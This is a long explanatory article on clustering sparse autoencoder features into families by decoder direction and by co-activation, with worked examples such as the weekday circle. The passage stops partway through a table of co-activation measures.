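# Grouping the features of a sparse dictionary into families and summarizing each family

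## What a feature family is and why features get grouped

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activations of a larger one, usually a language model, to break those activations into parts that a person can understand. Each part is a feature, and the full set of features is the SAE's dictionary. A feature family is a set of features from one dictionary, grouped by a stated criterion. The criterion may be geometric, statistical or textual, and much of the subject is difficult because these criteria produce different groups.

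Researchers began using sparse autoencoders (SAEs) because single neurons are often hard to explain. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction across many neurons. Researchers use SAEs to try to find those directions.

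### The encoder, the decoder and the label

A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and at each layer holds a vector of numbers for every token. Call that vector $x$. The encoder turns $x$ into one activation per feature:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

Here $w_i$ and $b_i$ are learned weights, and ReLU replaces any negative number with zero. The decoder then rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum:

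$$\hat{x} = b_{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

The vector $d_i$ is the decoder direction of feature $i$, that is, what the feature adds to the reconstruction when it is active. The dictionary normally has many more features than $x$ has entries, so there are countless ways to write $x$ as such a sum, and training has to favor the ones that use few features. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, minimized the average of

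$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\|d_i\|$$

over a large sample of activations. The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand term is the sparsity penalty, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The factor $\|d_i\|$ closes a loophole, since without it training could make every activation tiny and every decoder vector long, and so escape the penalty at no cost in accuracy. Many later SAEs drop the penalty and simply keep the $k$ largest activations, setting the rest to zero. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, point out that either objective rewards good reconstruction and sparsity, and that whether the dictionary recovers the model's own concepts is a separate matter.

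Training gives each feature a direction and a record of activations, but no label. In the pipeline that EleutherAI, an open research group, published in July 2024, a language model reads texts that activate the feature, with the activating tokens marked, and writes a short description of what they have in common. A model then receives only the description and a mixture of texts, and predicts which texts activate the feature. The detection score measures how accurate these predictions are. EleutherAI used fifty activating texts per feature, ranging from weak to strong activation, and twenty random texts that did not activate it. If the model correctly picks 45 of the fifty and wrongly picks 5 of the twenty, its balanced accuracy (the mean of the success rates on the two groups of texts) is (0.90 + 0.75) / 2, or about 0.83.

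A feature's label can be too broad or too narrow. If a feature is active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't", the label "the word stop" is too broad and "stop after don't" is too narrow. Testing on random texts seldom reveals that the first label is too broad, because few of those texts contain "stop". Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore rank a description higher when it also separates the feature from similar features, and a dictionary tends to contain many of these.

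Feature labels are cheap to produce but slow to read. EleutherAI put the cost of labeling and scoring 1.5 million features of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, at \$1,300 with an open model. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's mid-sized production model. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, so a person can still read the labels for a single token. But about 12 million features in the largest dictionary were active at least once in a test sample of ten million tokens, and reading their labels at ten seconds each would take about 33,000 hours.

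### Splitting, absorption and the scattering of related features

Long lists would matter less if every entry stood for a separate concept. Two effects of training prevent this.

Feature splitting occurs when a larger dictionary uses several narrow features where a smaller one used a single broad feature. The 1-million-feature dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet has one feature for San Francisco, the 4-million dictionary has two, and the 34-million dictionary has eleven. Splitting does little harm to anyone who knows it has happened, since the narrower features are usually easy to interpret, but no single feature covers the whole concept any longer.

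Absorption, in which a specific feature takes over the role of a general one on some tokens, is harder to notice. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied a feature of Google's Gemma 2 2B model that appears to mark tokens beginning with "s". It is active on most of them but not on "short". A separate feature for the word "short" is active there instead, and its decoder direction contains a component of the "starts with S" direction. When Chanin and colleagues removed that component, switching off the "short" feature no longer significantly affected the model's ability to name the first letter.

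The sparsity penalty explains why. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" are perpendicular directions of length 1, and the token "short" contains one unit of each. Two separate features rebuild the token exactly, at a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2 (times $\lambda$). A single feature pointing along the sum of the two directions also rebuilds it exactly, at a penalty of $\sqrt{2}$, about 1.41 (times $\lambda$). When one concept occurs only with another, training pushes the SAE toward the solution with the lower penalty. Chanin and colleagues confirmed this in a toy setting with four known concepts. An SAE recovered all four perfectly when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one could occur only with another. They also found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested.

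Both effects leave related features scattered, because the order of a dictionary is arbitrary. Swapping two entries together with their weights changes neither the reconstruction nor the loss, so training doesn't place related features next to each other. In one Gemma dictionary of about 16,000 entries, the feature for words in lowercase "l" is number 7112 and its uppercase counterpart is number 7657. A search through the labels would probably find both. That search fails in cases of absorption, because the feature that carries "starts with S" on the token "short" will have a label about the word "short".

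### Four things that "family" can mean

Researchers use "family", "cluster" and "group" for at least four relations between features, and a method that suits one of them may miss another.

Near-duplicates respond to almost the same inputs and have almost the same effect. Bricken and colleagues found three features for base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as letters and digits, in a dictionary of 4,096 features; a dictionary of 512 for the same model had only one. All three raise the probability of mostly the same next tokens. On closer reading, though, one responds more strongly to letters, another responds more strongly to digits, and the third responds to base64 that decodes to readable text. Near-duplicates are thus the safest features to merge for a quick overview, though merging them can still erase a distinction that the model makes.

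A family can also consist of a general concept (the parent) and its specific cases (the children), such as mathematics with algebra and geometry below it. Under Chanin and colleagues' strict definition, a child can be active only when its parent is. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses "feature family" for a frequently active parent and several rarer children within one dictionary. The children co-occur with the parent but seldom with each other. The paper distinguishes families from splitting, a relation between dictionaries of different sizes. *Tree SAE* (2026) objects that the strict definition lets a feature that is active nearly everywhere qualify as the parent of many unrelated features. Absorption causes the opposite error. It keeps a true parent from activating exactly where the child is active, so the definition misses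 the relation.

Days of the week are the standard example of features that jointly cover one continuous quantity. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found a cluster of features in GPT-2 whose combined reconstructions lie on a circle, with the seven days in calendar order. Two directions could span the circle's plane, but both would usually have to be active at once, so the sparsity penalty favors learning many features that each cover a small stretch of the circle. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, call this tiling. They also observed it for calendar years in Llama 3.1 8B, where some features recur every ten years with the last digit and others represent the decade. The label "Wednesday" correctly describes a single feature, but a list of such labels leaves out the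 order of the days, which is a property of the whole group.

In the loosest sense, a feature family is a group of features that share a topic. Around an immunology feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues found features for immunosuppression, influenza, immunoglobulins and vaccines. None of these is a version of another, and each can be active without the others. The same neighborhood includes a separate cluster for legal and social immunity, which is related through the meaning of the word "immunity" but shares almost no subject matter with the rest. Whether it is an error to include that cluster in the family depends on what the family is for.

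### Different criteria, different families

The choice of criterion determines which of these relations a grouping can find. Bhalla and colleagues compared five measures of similarity on nine features, three each for colors, days and temperature. Cosine similarity of the decoder directions (the cosine of the angle between two vectors) did not separate the three groups, and neither did the correlation of activation strengths. The two measures that separated them most cleanly were the conditional probability that one feature is active given that another is, and a statistical model in which a strong tendency not to be active together also counts as a link. Counting such tendencies matters for tiles, because a Wednesday feature and a Thursday feature may almost never be active on the same token.

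This seems to conflict with the result of Engels and colleagues, who found the days of the week in GPT-2 by clustering decoder directions. The two studies used different models and SAEs, and nine features make a small test. Geometry may also explain part of the disagreement. Suppose seven directions are evenly spaced on a flat circle. Neighboring days are about 51 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0.62, while Monday and Thursday are 154 degrees apart, with a cosine of −0.90. A method that links every pair with a cosine above 0.5 and then follows the links, as one of the methods of Engels and colleagues does, puts all seven days in one group, but a method that requires all members to be similar to one another splits them up. So "group by decoder direction" is an incomplete criterion unless it includes the rule for turning similarities into groups.

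Other criteria produce other families. *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs* (2026) compares features of GPT-2 Small by the network of tokens that occur together near their strong activations. The resulting clusters include punctuation-heavy patterns and code-like templates, which clustering by the cosine similarity of decoder vectors did not recover. The paper is a proof of concept on a synthetic corpus and presents its method as a complement to the older ones.

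### From a dictionary to a usable set of families

Grouping features into families and summarizing them takes six steps: choosing a criterion, grouping the features, testing the groups, naming them, drawing them, and using the result. The criterion comes first because it determines what the families can mean. Testing should come before naming, since a language model will usually produce a plausible name for any handful of labels, even a random one. Drawing places the families on a map, a practice that goes back to the plot of features in *Towards Monosemanticity*. Readers then use the families to browse the model or audit it for something in particular, which shows whether the families save them time.

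A finished result has to specify which features belong to which family and whether a feature may belong to several. Families can overlap. *When Trees Are Not Enough* (2026) reports a feature in Gemma 2 2B with three parents, each of which is also active in many places where the child is not. The result also has to give each family a name and a short description, with a measure of how well they fit, because a sentence written to cover five features may describe none of them well. O'Neill and colleagues tested fit by having a language model predict, from the family description alone, which paper abstracts would activate the family. Across six dictionaries trained on astronomy and machine-learning abstracts, the typical F1 score (which combines the share of correct predictions with the share of activating abstracts found) ranged from 0.73 to 0.86.

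The last requirement, a list of the features left out, is easy to forget. O'Neill and colleagues included only features whose own labels predicted activations well, and even so, the share of features that ended up in a family with a well-fitting description was between 0.23 and 0.41. In their largest astronomy dictionary, which has 9,216 features, the share was 0.24, so about 7,000 features were left out. Someone auditing a model for a rare behavior has no reason to assume that the relevant feature is among the roughly 2,200 in those families.

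## Grouping features by decoder direction

Decoder direction is the cheapest criterion for a family, because it needs only the trained weights of the SAE. No text has to pass through the language model, and an ordinary computer can compare all 16,384 features of a small dictionary in seconds. The method assumes that two features which add almost the same vector to the reconstruction mean almost the same thing to the later layers of the model. Its measure is the cosine similarity of the two decoder directions:

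$$\cos(d_i, d_j) = \frac{d_i \cdot d_j}{\|d_i\|\,\|d_j\|}$$

The value is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones, whatever their lengths.

### What counts as close

In a space with thousands of dimensions, almost any two directions are nearly perpendicular. The cosines between random unit vectors in $d$ dimensions average zero, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$. Gemma 2 2B has activation vectors of 2,304 numbers, so the standard deviation is 1/48, or about 0.02. The largest of some 16,000 random draws is usually almost four standard deviations above the mean, so a random vector in a dictionary of 16,384 would have a cosine of about 0.08 with its nearest neighbor. Among all 134 million pairs in such a dictionary, the closest pair would have a cosine of about 0.12. GPT-2 Small has only 768 dimensions, so the nearest of 25,000 random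 vectors would have a cosine of about 0.14. A cosine of 0.13 between nearest neighbors would therefore be remarkable for random vectors in Gemma 2 2B but ordinary in GPT-2 Small.

These figures do little more than rule out chance. Real decoder directions do not spread evenly over all dimensions, and any component they share raises every cosine. If a tenth of each vector's squared length lay in one common direction, unrelated pairs would have an average cosine of 0.1. It is safer to compare each feature's nearest neighbors with randomly chosen pairs from the same dictionary.

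Published cosine thresholds are far above the chance level and are higher for stronger claims, though none is derived from theory. Engels and colleagues linked features into groups at a cosine of 0.5 (60 degrees). *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) treated features from two training runs as the same at 0.7 (46 degrees). Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, required 0.90 (26 degrees) to count a known direction as recovered.

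Features that a person would group together can have cosines below all of these thresholds. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) takes the best feature for each of 23 word beginnings that start with "a" ("ab", "ac" and so on) and compares the 22 distinct decoder directions that result. In a dictionary of 32,768 features, the median cosine over the 231 pairs is 0.14. In a dictionary of 131,072 features, it is 0.008, which is what unrelated directions would give. The larger dictionary also allowed twice as many active features per token, so size may not be the only cause. Still, grouping with a threshold that works on a small dictionary can find nothing in a larger one.

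### K-means, agglomerative clustering and HDBSCAN

K-means requires the number of families, $K$, in advance. The analyst scales every decoder vector to length 1, picks $K$ starting centers and assigns each feature to the center with the highest cosine similarity to its decoder vector. Each center then moves to the average of its members' vectors, rescaled to length 1. These two steps, assigning and averaging, repeat until no feature changes family.

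This method assigns every feature to a family, even features that resemble no others. Similarity to the family's center tends to make the families look better than they are, because the center is the average of the members. With $K$ = 1,000, a dictionary of 16,384 features has about 16 features per family, and 16 mutually perpendicular vectors each have a cosine of $1/\sqrt{16}$ = 0.25 with their average. That is three times the nearest-neighbor level for random vectors in Gemma 2 2B, even though the 16 vectors are unrelated. The average cosine between pairs of members is a better check, since it stays near zero when the members are unrelated. Low pairwise values in large families suggest that $K$ is too small. If near-duplicates sit in different families, $K$ is probably too large, and if the families change with the starting centers, the dictionary may have no natural division at that size.

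Agglomerative clustering starts with every feature in its own group and repeatedly merges the two closest groups, which produces a tree. The analyst chooses how to measure the distance between groups and then where to cut the tree. Single linkage uses the similarity of the two groups' most similar pair of members, complete linkage uses that of the least similar pair, and average linkage uses the mean over all pairs. For the weekday circle of the previous section, single linkage finds the whole family at a cosine cut of 0.62, whereas complete linkage would need a cut of −0.90, by which point nearly the whole dictionary would have merged. However, single linkage can join two separate families if one stray feature lies halfway between them. The usual sign of this is one enormous group beside thousands of single features. Memory also limits clustering, since a full table of cosines takes about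 1 gigabyte for 16,384 features and about 4 terabytes for a million. For large dictionaries, it is more practical to store only each feature's few nearest neighbors.

HDBSCAN, a density-based algorithm, does not ask for the number of families and may leave features out. It first measures how crowded the surroundings of each feature are, by taking the distance to its $m$-th nearest neighbor, called the core distance. With distance defined as one minus cosine, it then replaces the distance between two features $a$ and $b$ by

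$$\max\{\mathrm{core}_m(a),\ \mathrm{core}_m(b),\ 1-\cos(a,b)\}$$

so that a feature in an empty region is far from everything. The algorithm connects all features by the shortest possible tree of links and removes the links from longest to shortest. Groups break off as it does so. It discards any group below a minimum size, keeps the groups that survive over the widest range of distances, and labels the remaining features as noise. An optional setting, $\varepsilon$, stops it from splitting groups whose parts lie closer together than that distance.

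The minimum size and $m$ thus determine what counts as a family. A minimum size of three excludes every isolated pair of near-duplicates. If nearly all features are labeled as noise, the settings require denser groups than the dictionary contains. If one cluster holds most of the features, the required density is too low.

### HDBSCAN on GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B

In an informal post, a small team describes running HDBSCAN with cosine similarity on the decoder matrices of SAEs for each layer of GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B. For the layer-by-layer run, the team reports a minimum family size of 3, $m$ = 3 and $\varepsilon$ = 0.3. If the team measured distance as one minus cosine, this $\varepsilon$ keeps groups together when their cosine similarity is at least 0.7.

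Most features did not cluster. HDBSCAN labeled more than 90% of features as noise in every layer of Gemma 2 2B, so at most about 1,600 of a dictionary's 16,000 features belonged to any family. In GPT-2 Small, layer 4 had the best result, with about 35% of its features in clusters, but under some settings more than 90% of the last layer's features were also labeled as noise. The team had hoped that the noise group would collect useless features, such as those active only on the marker that opens a text, but concluded that HDBSCAN labeled features as noise too readily for that to work. The team got mixed results with k-means and agglomerative clustering.

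Some of the clusters that did form are easy to interpret. One in layer 0 of GPT-2 Small has 17 features for compass directions, including separate features for "northern", "southern" and "Western". A cluster in layer 5 has eight features for days of the week and the word "Yesterday", and a two-dimensional projection of these features shows the circular arrangement that Engels and colleagues had reported. Another cluster in the same layer has five features for different uses of the word "side", and a similar one covers "points" as percentages, scores and directions.

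Decoder geometry evidently reflects both meaning, as in the compass and weekday clusters, and spelling, as in the "side" cluster. A person who wants a map of topics would have to separate the two by other means. The team also selected the examples itself. It did not report what share of the clusters made sense or compare them with clusters of random vectors, so the study shows that the decoder matrix contains some good families but not how common they are.

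A feature that counts as noise has few neighbors in decoder direction, but it may still be related in meaning to other features. The word-beginning features above, for example, would all count as noise in the larger dictionary. O'Neill and colleagues, who grouped features into families by co-activation, likewise found no block structure in their decoder matrix.

### Groups that span a subspace

All three algorithms look for features that cluster around a point or form a dense chain. But some families fill a plane or another low-dimensional subspace, and their members point in quite different directions within it. The weekday circle is an example, because the sparsity penalty favors many features spread around the circle over two that span its plane. Engels and colleagues observed the same effect when they trained small SAEs on artificial circles. In an SAE with two features, both shared the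 whole circle, while in one with ten, the features spread out along it.

They therefore searched real models for clusters by following chains of neighbors. For Mistral 7B, with 65,536 features per dictionary, they linked each feature to its two nearest neighbors, removed links with a cosine below 0.5 and took every connected set as a cluster. In one layer, this produced about 2,700 clusters, each with 2 to 1,000 features. For GPT-2 Small, they used spectral clustering to divide about 25,000 features into 1,000 clusters. This method uses the network of similarities to give the features new coordinates, which place features close together if a chain of close neighbors joins them. For each cluster, they then rebuilt the activations from its members alone, projected the results onto two dimensions and checked whether the plot showed something other than two separate features plotted together.

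Two indices made that check automatic. For a cloud of two-dimensional points $f$,

$$S(f) = \min_{\text{rotations}} I(a;b), \qquad M_\varepsilon(f) = \max_{v,\,c}\ P\!\left(|v\cdot f + c| < \varepsilon\sqrt{E[(v\cdot f + c)^2]}\right)$$

The separability index $S$ is the minimum mutual information (how much knowing one coordinate reveals about the other) over all rotations of the axes. It is zero if the cloud consists of two independent quantities. The mixture index $M_\varepsilon$ is the largest share of points that a thin straight band can hold, and it is high if the cloud consists of lines that are active at different times. A circle should have a high $S$ and a low $M_\varepsilon$. When Engels and colleagues ranked the 1,000 GPT-2 clusters by $S(1-M_\varepsilon)$, days of the week came 9th, years of the twentieth century 15th and months 28th.

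They looked at about 500 GPT-2 clusters and 2,000 Mistral clusters by eye and found no obviously interpretable examples apart from these calendar circles. They could not say whether other examples lie in more than two dimensions, were missed by the clustering, or are rare. The clusters also depended on the cosine threshold. At low values every feature fell into one cluster, and at high values every feature was alone. The weekday cluster appeared only at values in between, though over a fairly wide range.

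At least one model, Mistral 7B, uses the weekday circle. Engels and colleagues gave it problems such as "Two days from Monday is", and it solved 31 of 49. They then replaced the activation's position on the circle with that of another day and measured the logit difference (the score of the old answer minus that of the new), where a more negative value means a stronger shift to the new answer. At layer 8, a circle fitted directly to activations from the task gave −2.58, and one fitted in the plane of the feature cluster was nearly as effective, at −2.01. When both were applied to layer 6 without refitting, the cluster's plane still gave −2.32, while the directly fitted circle had no effect (0.029). GPT-2's dictionary contains the same circle, but GPT-2 solved only 8 of the 49 problems, so a well-formed family in the weights is not evidence that the model can compute with it.

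Calendar circles are probably not typical of decoder clusters. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) clusters published dictionaries for the same two models, again with a 0.5 threshold for Mistral 7B, and measures how many dimensions hold 80% of the variation among a cluster's directions. The median ratio of features to dimensions was 1.67 for Mistral 7B and 2.18 for GPT-2. Ten perpendicular vectors would score 1.25, because eight dimensions hold 80% of their variation. A typical cluster of ten therefore needs five or six dimensions, which is fewer than perpendicular vectors need but well above the two needed for a circle.

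K-subspace clustering searches for such groups directly. It works like k-means, with a subspace in place of each center. The algorithm assigns each feature to the subspace that contains the largest part of its direction, refits each subspace to its members, and repeats. If the seven weekday directions lie in a plane, that plane fits them exactly, however far apart Monday and Thursday are. The analyst must choose the number of subspaces and their dimension. The method can overfit, since any three directions fit some three-dimensional subspace exactly.

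Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, applied the method to all 16,384 decoder directions of an SAE for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, looking for belief geometries. For example, a model that tracks whether a text is instructional, promotional or technical could store its current probabilities as a point in a triangle, with certainty at the corners and uncertainty in the middle. Small transformers trained on artificial sequences are known to do this, and the pipeline recovered all five known components of one such model.

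For Gemma, Levinson ran the clustering with 512 and with 768 subspaces and kept clusters of at least three dimensions. Another network then fitted triangles and their higher-dimensional counterparts to the activations reconstructed by each cluster. Thirteen clusters, with 4 to 26 features each, passed a screen for suitable shape. As a control, he randomly divided the features into groups of the same sizes, and three of those groups passed the same screen.

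A triangular shape is weak evidence that the model represents mixtures, since features that each cover one corner will produce a triangle even if it never does. Levinson's main test was therefore whether position in the triangle predicts the next token better than the cluster's best single feature does. He compared the two on 50 tokens, once for activations near the corners and once for those in the interior. Of the thirteen clusters, three passed near the corners and four passed in the interior. Two of these passed both tests, so five clusters passed at least one. None of the random groups passed either test.

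Levinson pushed the model's activations toward a chosen corner of the triangle and checked whether the text changed to match. One cluster of six features, which seems to track grammatical person, also scored highest on this test, at 0.419, compared with 0.150 to 0.358 for the random groups. But its predictive advantage disappeared in the interior of the triangle, where a genuine mixture should show most clearly, and a language model could not reliably recognize the texts at one of its three corners.

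Levinson calls the evidence preliminary, and the control had only three random groups. If five of the sixteen groups had passed by chance, all three random ones would still have failed 29% of the time. Eight of the thirteen clusters with the right shape failed the predictive test, which is a more useful result for anyone building families.

### Several features for one continuous quantity

Levinson's worry about corners is a case of the tiling described in the previous section. Bhalla and colleagues set out when an SAE does this and when it finds something simpler. They say that a dictionary captures a curved quantity if one small, fixed set of features $S$ rebuilds every point $x$ on it:

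$$\Big\|x - \sum_{i \in S} f_i(x)\,d_i\Big\| \le \varepsilon$$

with no more features in $S$ than the quantity needs dimensions. If the SAE has more features available for the quantity than that, nothing forces it to reuse the same ones everywhere, and it can assign different features to different regions. In the extreme case, which Bhalla and colleagues call shattering, the regions hardly overlap. In the middle lies dilution, where many partly redundant features are active at each point.

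They tested this on artificial data with 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and spirals, using SAEs with 512 features. The SAEs captured the shapes best when about four features were active at a time. The shapes shattered when fewer were active and became diluted when more were. Real dictionaries for layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B were in the diluted state. Across five types of SAE, adding features kept improving the reconstruction of a quantity even when there were already many more features than the dimensions it occupies.

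Cosine-based grouping has trouble with two kinds of families. Features that together capture a quantity may be almost perpendicular, like the axes of a graph. Features that tile a quantity are similar only to their neighbors, and how similar depends on the number of features. For features evenly spaced on a flat circle, geometry gives the following cosine similarities between neighbors.

| Features on the circle | Angle between neighbors | Cosine between neighbors |
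|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90° | 0.00 |
| 6 | 60° | 0.50 |
| 7 | 51° | 0.62 |
| 8 | 45° | 0.71 |
| 14 | 26° | 0.90 |
| 24 | 15° | 0.97 |

A threshold of 0.5 can link the whole circle only if at least six features tile it, and a threshold of 0.7 needs eight. The same concept could be a family in one dictionary and a set of separate features in another. A component shared by all the directions makes linking easier. Engels and colleagues describe the weekday structure as closer to a cone than to a flat circle, with one common axis for intensity. If half of each direction's squared length lay along such an axis, neighboring days would have a cosine of 0.81. Monday and Thursday would still have a cosine of only 0.05, so a method that compares all pairs would still treat them as unrelated.

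Tiling can also fill a dictionary with members of a single family. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs on an artificial circle and found that the loss kept falling as dozens of features divided it more finely. A large SAE may therefore reduce its loss more by adding features to a common quantity than by learning a rare concept. Suppose the $i$-th most common concept occurs with a frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$ and $n$ features reduce the loss on one concept to $n^{-\beta}$. If $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, the number of concepts that a dictionary of $N$ features learns grows only as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$. In one simulation with a single tiled quantity, 100 million features covered only 3 million concepts. The features that tile such a quantity would have cosines close to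 1 and be easy to group.

We don't know whether this happens in real SAEs. Michaud and colleagues do not know the true values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$. When their artificial data also varied in distance from the center, as real activations may, the SAEs stopped tiling early.

Even the standard example, the circle of days of the week, may not be continuous. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" shifts the activation toward Sunday and "very late" shifts it toward Tuesday. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) measured this shift in Llama 3.1 8B for 22 clock times. The shift never exceeded 6.3 degrees, while neighboring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved the activation about as much. Pushing the activation along the circle hardly changed the hour that the model predicted for a train. In about 33,000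 excerpts of ordinary web text, the activations clustered at the seven days and left the arcs between them empty.

Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate weekday states that happen to lie on a circle, so a list of seven features may lose less information than the circle suggests. The calendar order is still a property of the group, but a family summary has little to describe between Wednesday and Thursday.

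### What a feature writes and when it is active

The main objection to every method in this section is that the decoder direction shows only what a feature adds to the reconstruction, while the encoder determines when the feature is active. Two features could add nearly the same vector, one in English text and the other in French, and grouping by decoder cosine similarity would treat them as duplicates. Bhalla and colleagues argue more generally that whether features belong to one quantity depends on which of them are active together, and that decoder directions may not show this.

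Bal measured how often a feature's decoder direction matches a concept but the feature never activates on it, using a small artificial model that stores 22 known concepts in eight dimensions. He trained SAEs of 128 features on the model, matched each concept to the feature with the closest decoder direction, and presented each concept 500 times. In a deliberately poor SAE, which kept 13 features active at a time, 17 of the 22 matched features never activated on their concept. In a good SAE, which kept four active at a time, 2 of the 22 never did, although both matched their concept with a cosine above 0.9999.

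The abstract of Bal's paper describes the 17 of 22 (77%) as a share of the matches that passed the 0.90 threshold, but the text identifies only one of the 17 as above it, at 0.92. Most of the others were poor matches. When Bal retrained both SAEs under stricter controls and counted only matches above the threshold, 3 of 18 were never active in the poor SAE and 2 of 22 in the good one, as before. For a published dictionary for GPT-2 Small, he had to estimate each concept's direction from a handful of prompts, and he lowered the threshold to 0.5. Only 7 of 83 concepts had a match, and 1 of those 7 features was never active.

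All five silent matches in the retrained SAEs have the same cause. The artificial model stored two concepts in opposite directions along one line, and the SAE learned one feature for that line. Bal's matching ignores the sign of the cosine, so the feature counts as a match for both concepts, but it can be active for only one. A grouping method can avoid this problem by keeping the sign, which puts opposite directions at −1, as far apart as possible. The audit is therefore weaker evidence against cosine-based families than its headline number suggests. It also tests matches between features and known concepts, so it provides no direct evidence about pairs of features.

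Bal also found that one decoder direction in GPT-2 was the closest match for eight unrelated concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. He could not tell whether the feature itself is a mixture or whether his estimated directions share some irrelevant component. This observation may matter more for families because, if such hub features are common, single linkage will join unrelated families through them.

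*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) argues that decoder cosine is the right measure of redundancy because sparsity shapes the encoder's directions more than meaning does. To keep a feature silent on most inputs, training turns its encoder direction almost perpendicular to the average activation, so features with similar encoder directions may represent different concepts. This is a good reason not to cluster encoder vectors, but it doesn't address the proposal by Bhalla and colleagues to compare the activations themselves.

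Some evidence suggests that comparing features by their encoder directions usually gives similar results to comparing them by their decoder directions. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) matches the features of a published Gemma dictionary to those of another SAE by decoder and, separately, by encoder. Most features with a close decoder match also had a close encoder match, but for a smaller group the two methods gave different matches.

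Decoder directions can show a relation that activations don't show. In the previous section's worked example of absorption, the "short" feature and the "starts with S" feature are never active on the same token, but their cosine is 0.71, enough to link them at any threshold up to 0.7. Engels and colleagues suggested combining both kinds of evidence by scoring each pair of features with the larger of their cosine and their Jaccard similarity, which is the number of tokens on which both are active divided by the number on which at least one is.

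## Grouping features that are active together

The Jaccard similarity that Engels and colleagues wanted to combine with the cosine is one of several measures of co-activation, all based on the same count. An analyst runs a sample of text through the language model and its SAE, divides the text into stretches, and records which features are active in each one. The count $n_{ij}$ is the number of stretches in which features $i$ and $j$ are both active, and $n_{ii}$ is the number in which feature $i$ is active. A family is a set of features that are active in the same stretches unusually often.

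The sample has to be large, because most of the 134 million pairs in a dictionary of 16,384 features rarely meet. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) derives a baseline for an SAE that keeps $k$ of its $p$ features active on each token. If the active features were a uniformly random draw, any given pair would be active together with probability

$$\frac{k(k-1)}{p(p-1)}$$

With 41 of 16,384 features active on each token, an average pair would be active together about six times in a million tokens. But features differ greatly in how often they are active, so common pairs occur together thousands of times and many rare pairs never do. A zero in the table of counts may therefore mean that two features exclude each other, or only that the sample was too small.

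### Threshold, window and corpus

Before counting, the analyst has to decide when a feature is active. Any activation above zero can count, but SAEs produce many weak activations, which a higher threshold removes. The two studies that take up most of this section used thresholds of 1 and 1.5. A fixed threshold is stricter for features with smaller activations. At 1.5, a feature whose activations peak at 3 loses many of them, while one whose activations reach 50 loses few. The threshold also requires decoder vectors of a fixed length, since a feature with a longer vector can contribute the same amount to the reconstruction with a smaller activation.

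Two features count as active together if both activate within the same window of text, which can be a single token, a block of, say, 256 tokens, or a whole document. The Wednesday and Thursday features almost never activate on the same token, but both will activate in the same block whenever a text contains a timetable. Longer windows also increase the similarity between unrelated features. If two unrelated features each activate at random on one token in a hundred, their expected Jaccard similarity is about 0.005 when counted by token. But a block of 256 tokens contains at least one activation of a given feature with probability $1 - 0.99^{256}$, or about 0.92, so their similarity is about 0.86 when counted by block. Real activations come in bursts, which weakens the effect, but scores from different windows are still not comparable.

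The corpus determines which features can be active together. Features for Python code and French grammar may never be active in the same block of ordinary web text, but they would often be active together in French programming tutorials. Co-activation families therefore describe how a dictionary behaves on a particular kind of text.

### Five measures and a worked example

Raw counts mostly reflect how common the features are, so the next step is to turn them into a score. Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, compared five scores. Three of them ignore the stretches in which neither feature is active:

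$$\text{Jaccard} = \frac{n_{ij}}{n_{ii}+n_{jj}-n_{ij}} \qquad \text{Dice} = \frac{2n_{ij}}{n_{ii}+n_{jj}} \qquad \text{overlap} = \frac{n_{ij}}{\min(n_{ii},\,n_{jj})}$$

The simple matching coefficient (SMC) and the phi coefficient use those stretches as well. Let $m_{11}$ be the number of stretches with both features, $m_{00}$ the number with neither, $m_{10}$ and $m_{01}$ the numbers with only one of them, and $N$ the total. Then

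$$\text{SMC} = \frac{m_{11}+m_{00}}{N} \qquad \phi = \frac{m_{11}m_{00}-m_{10}m_{01}}{\sqrt{n_{ii}(N-n_{ii})\;n_{jj}(N-n_{jj})}}$$

In a hypothetical sample of 10,000 blocks, feature A is active in 500, B in 400, and both in 300. That leaves 200 blocks with only A, 100 with only B and 9,400 with neither. A rare feature C is active in 20 blocks, all of them among A's 500. Two other rare features, D and E, are active in 20 blocks each but never in the same block. F and G are very common, unrelated features. Each is active in 9,000 blocks, and both are active in 8,100, exactly as many as chance predicts.

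| Pair | Jaccard | Dice | Overlap | SMC | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B (often together) | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.750 | 0.970 | 0.656 |
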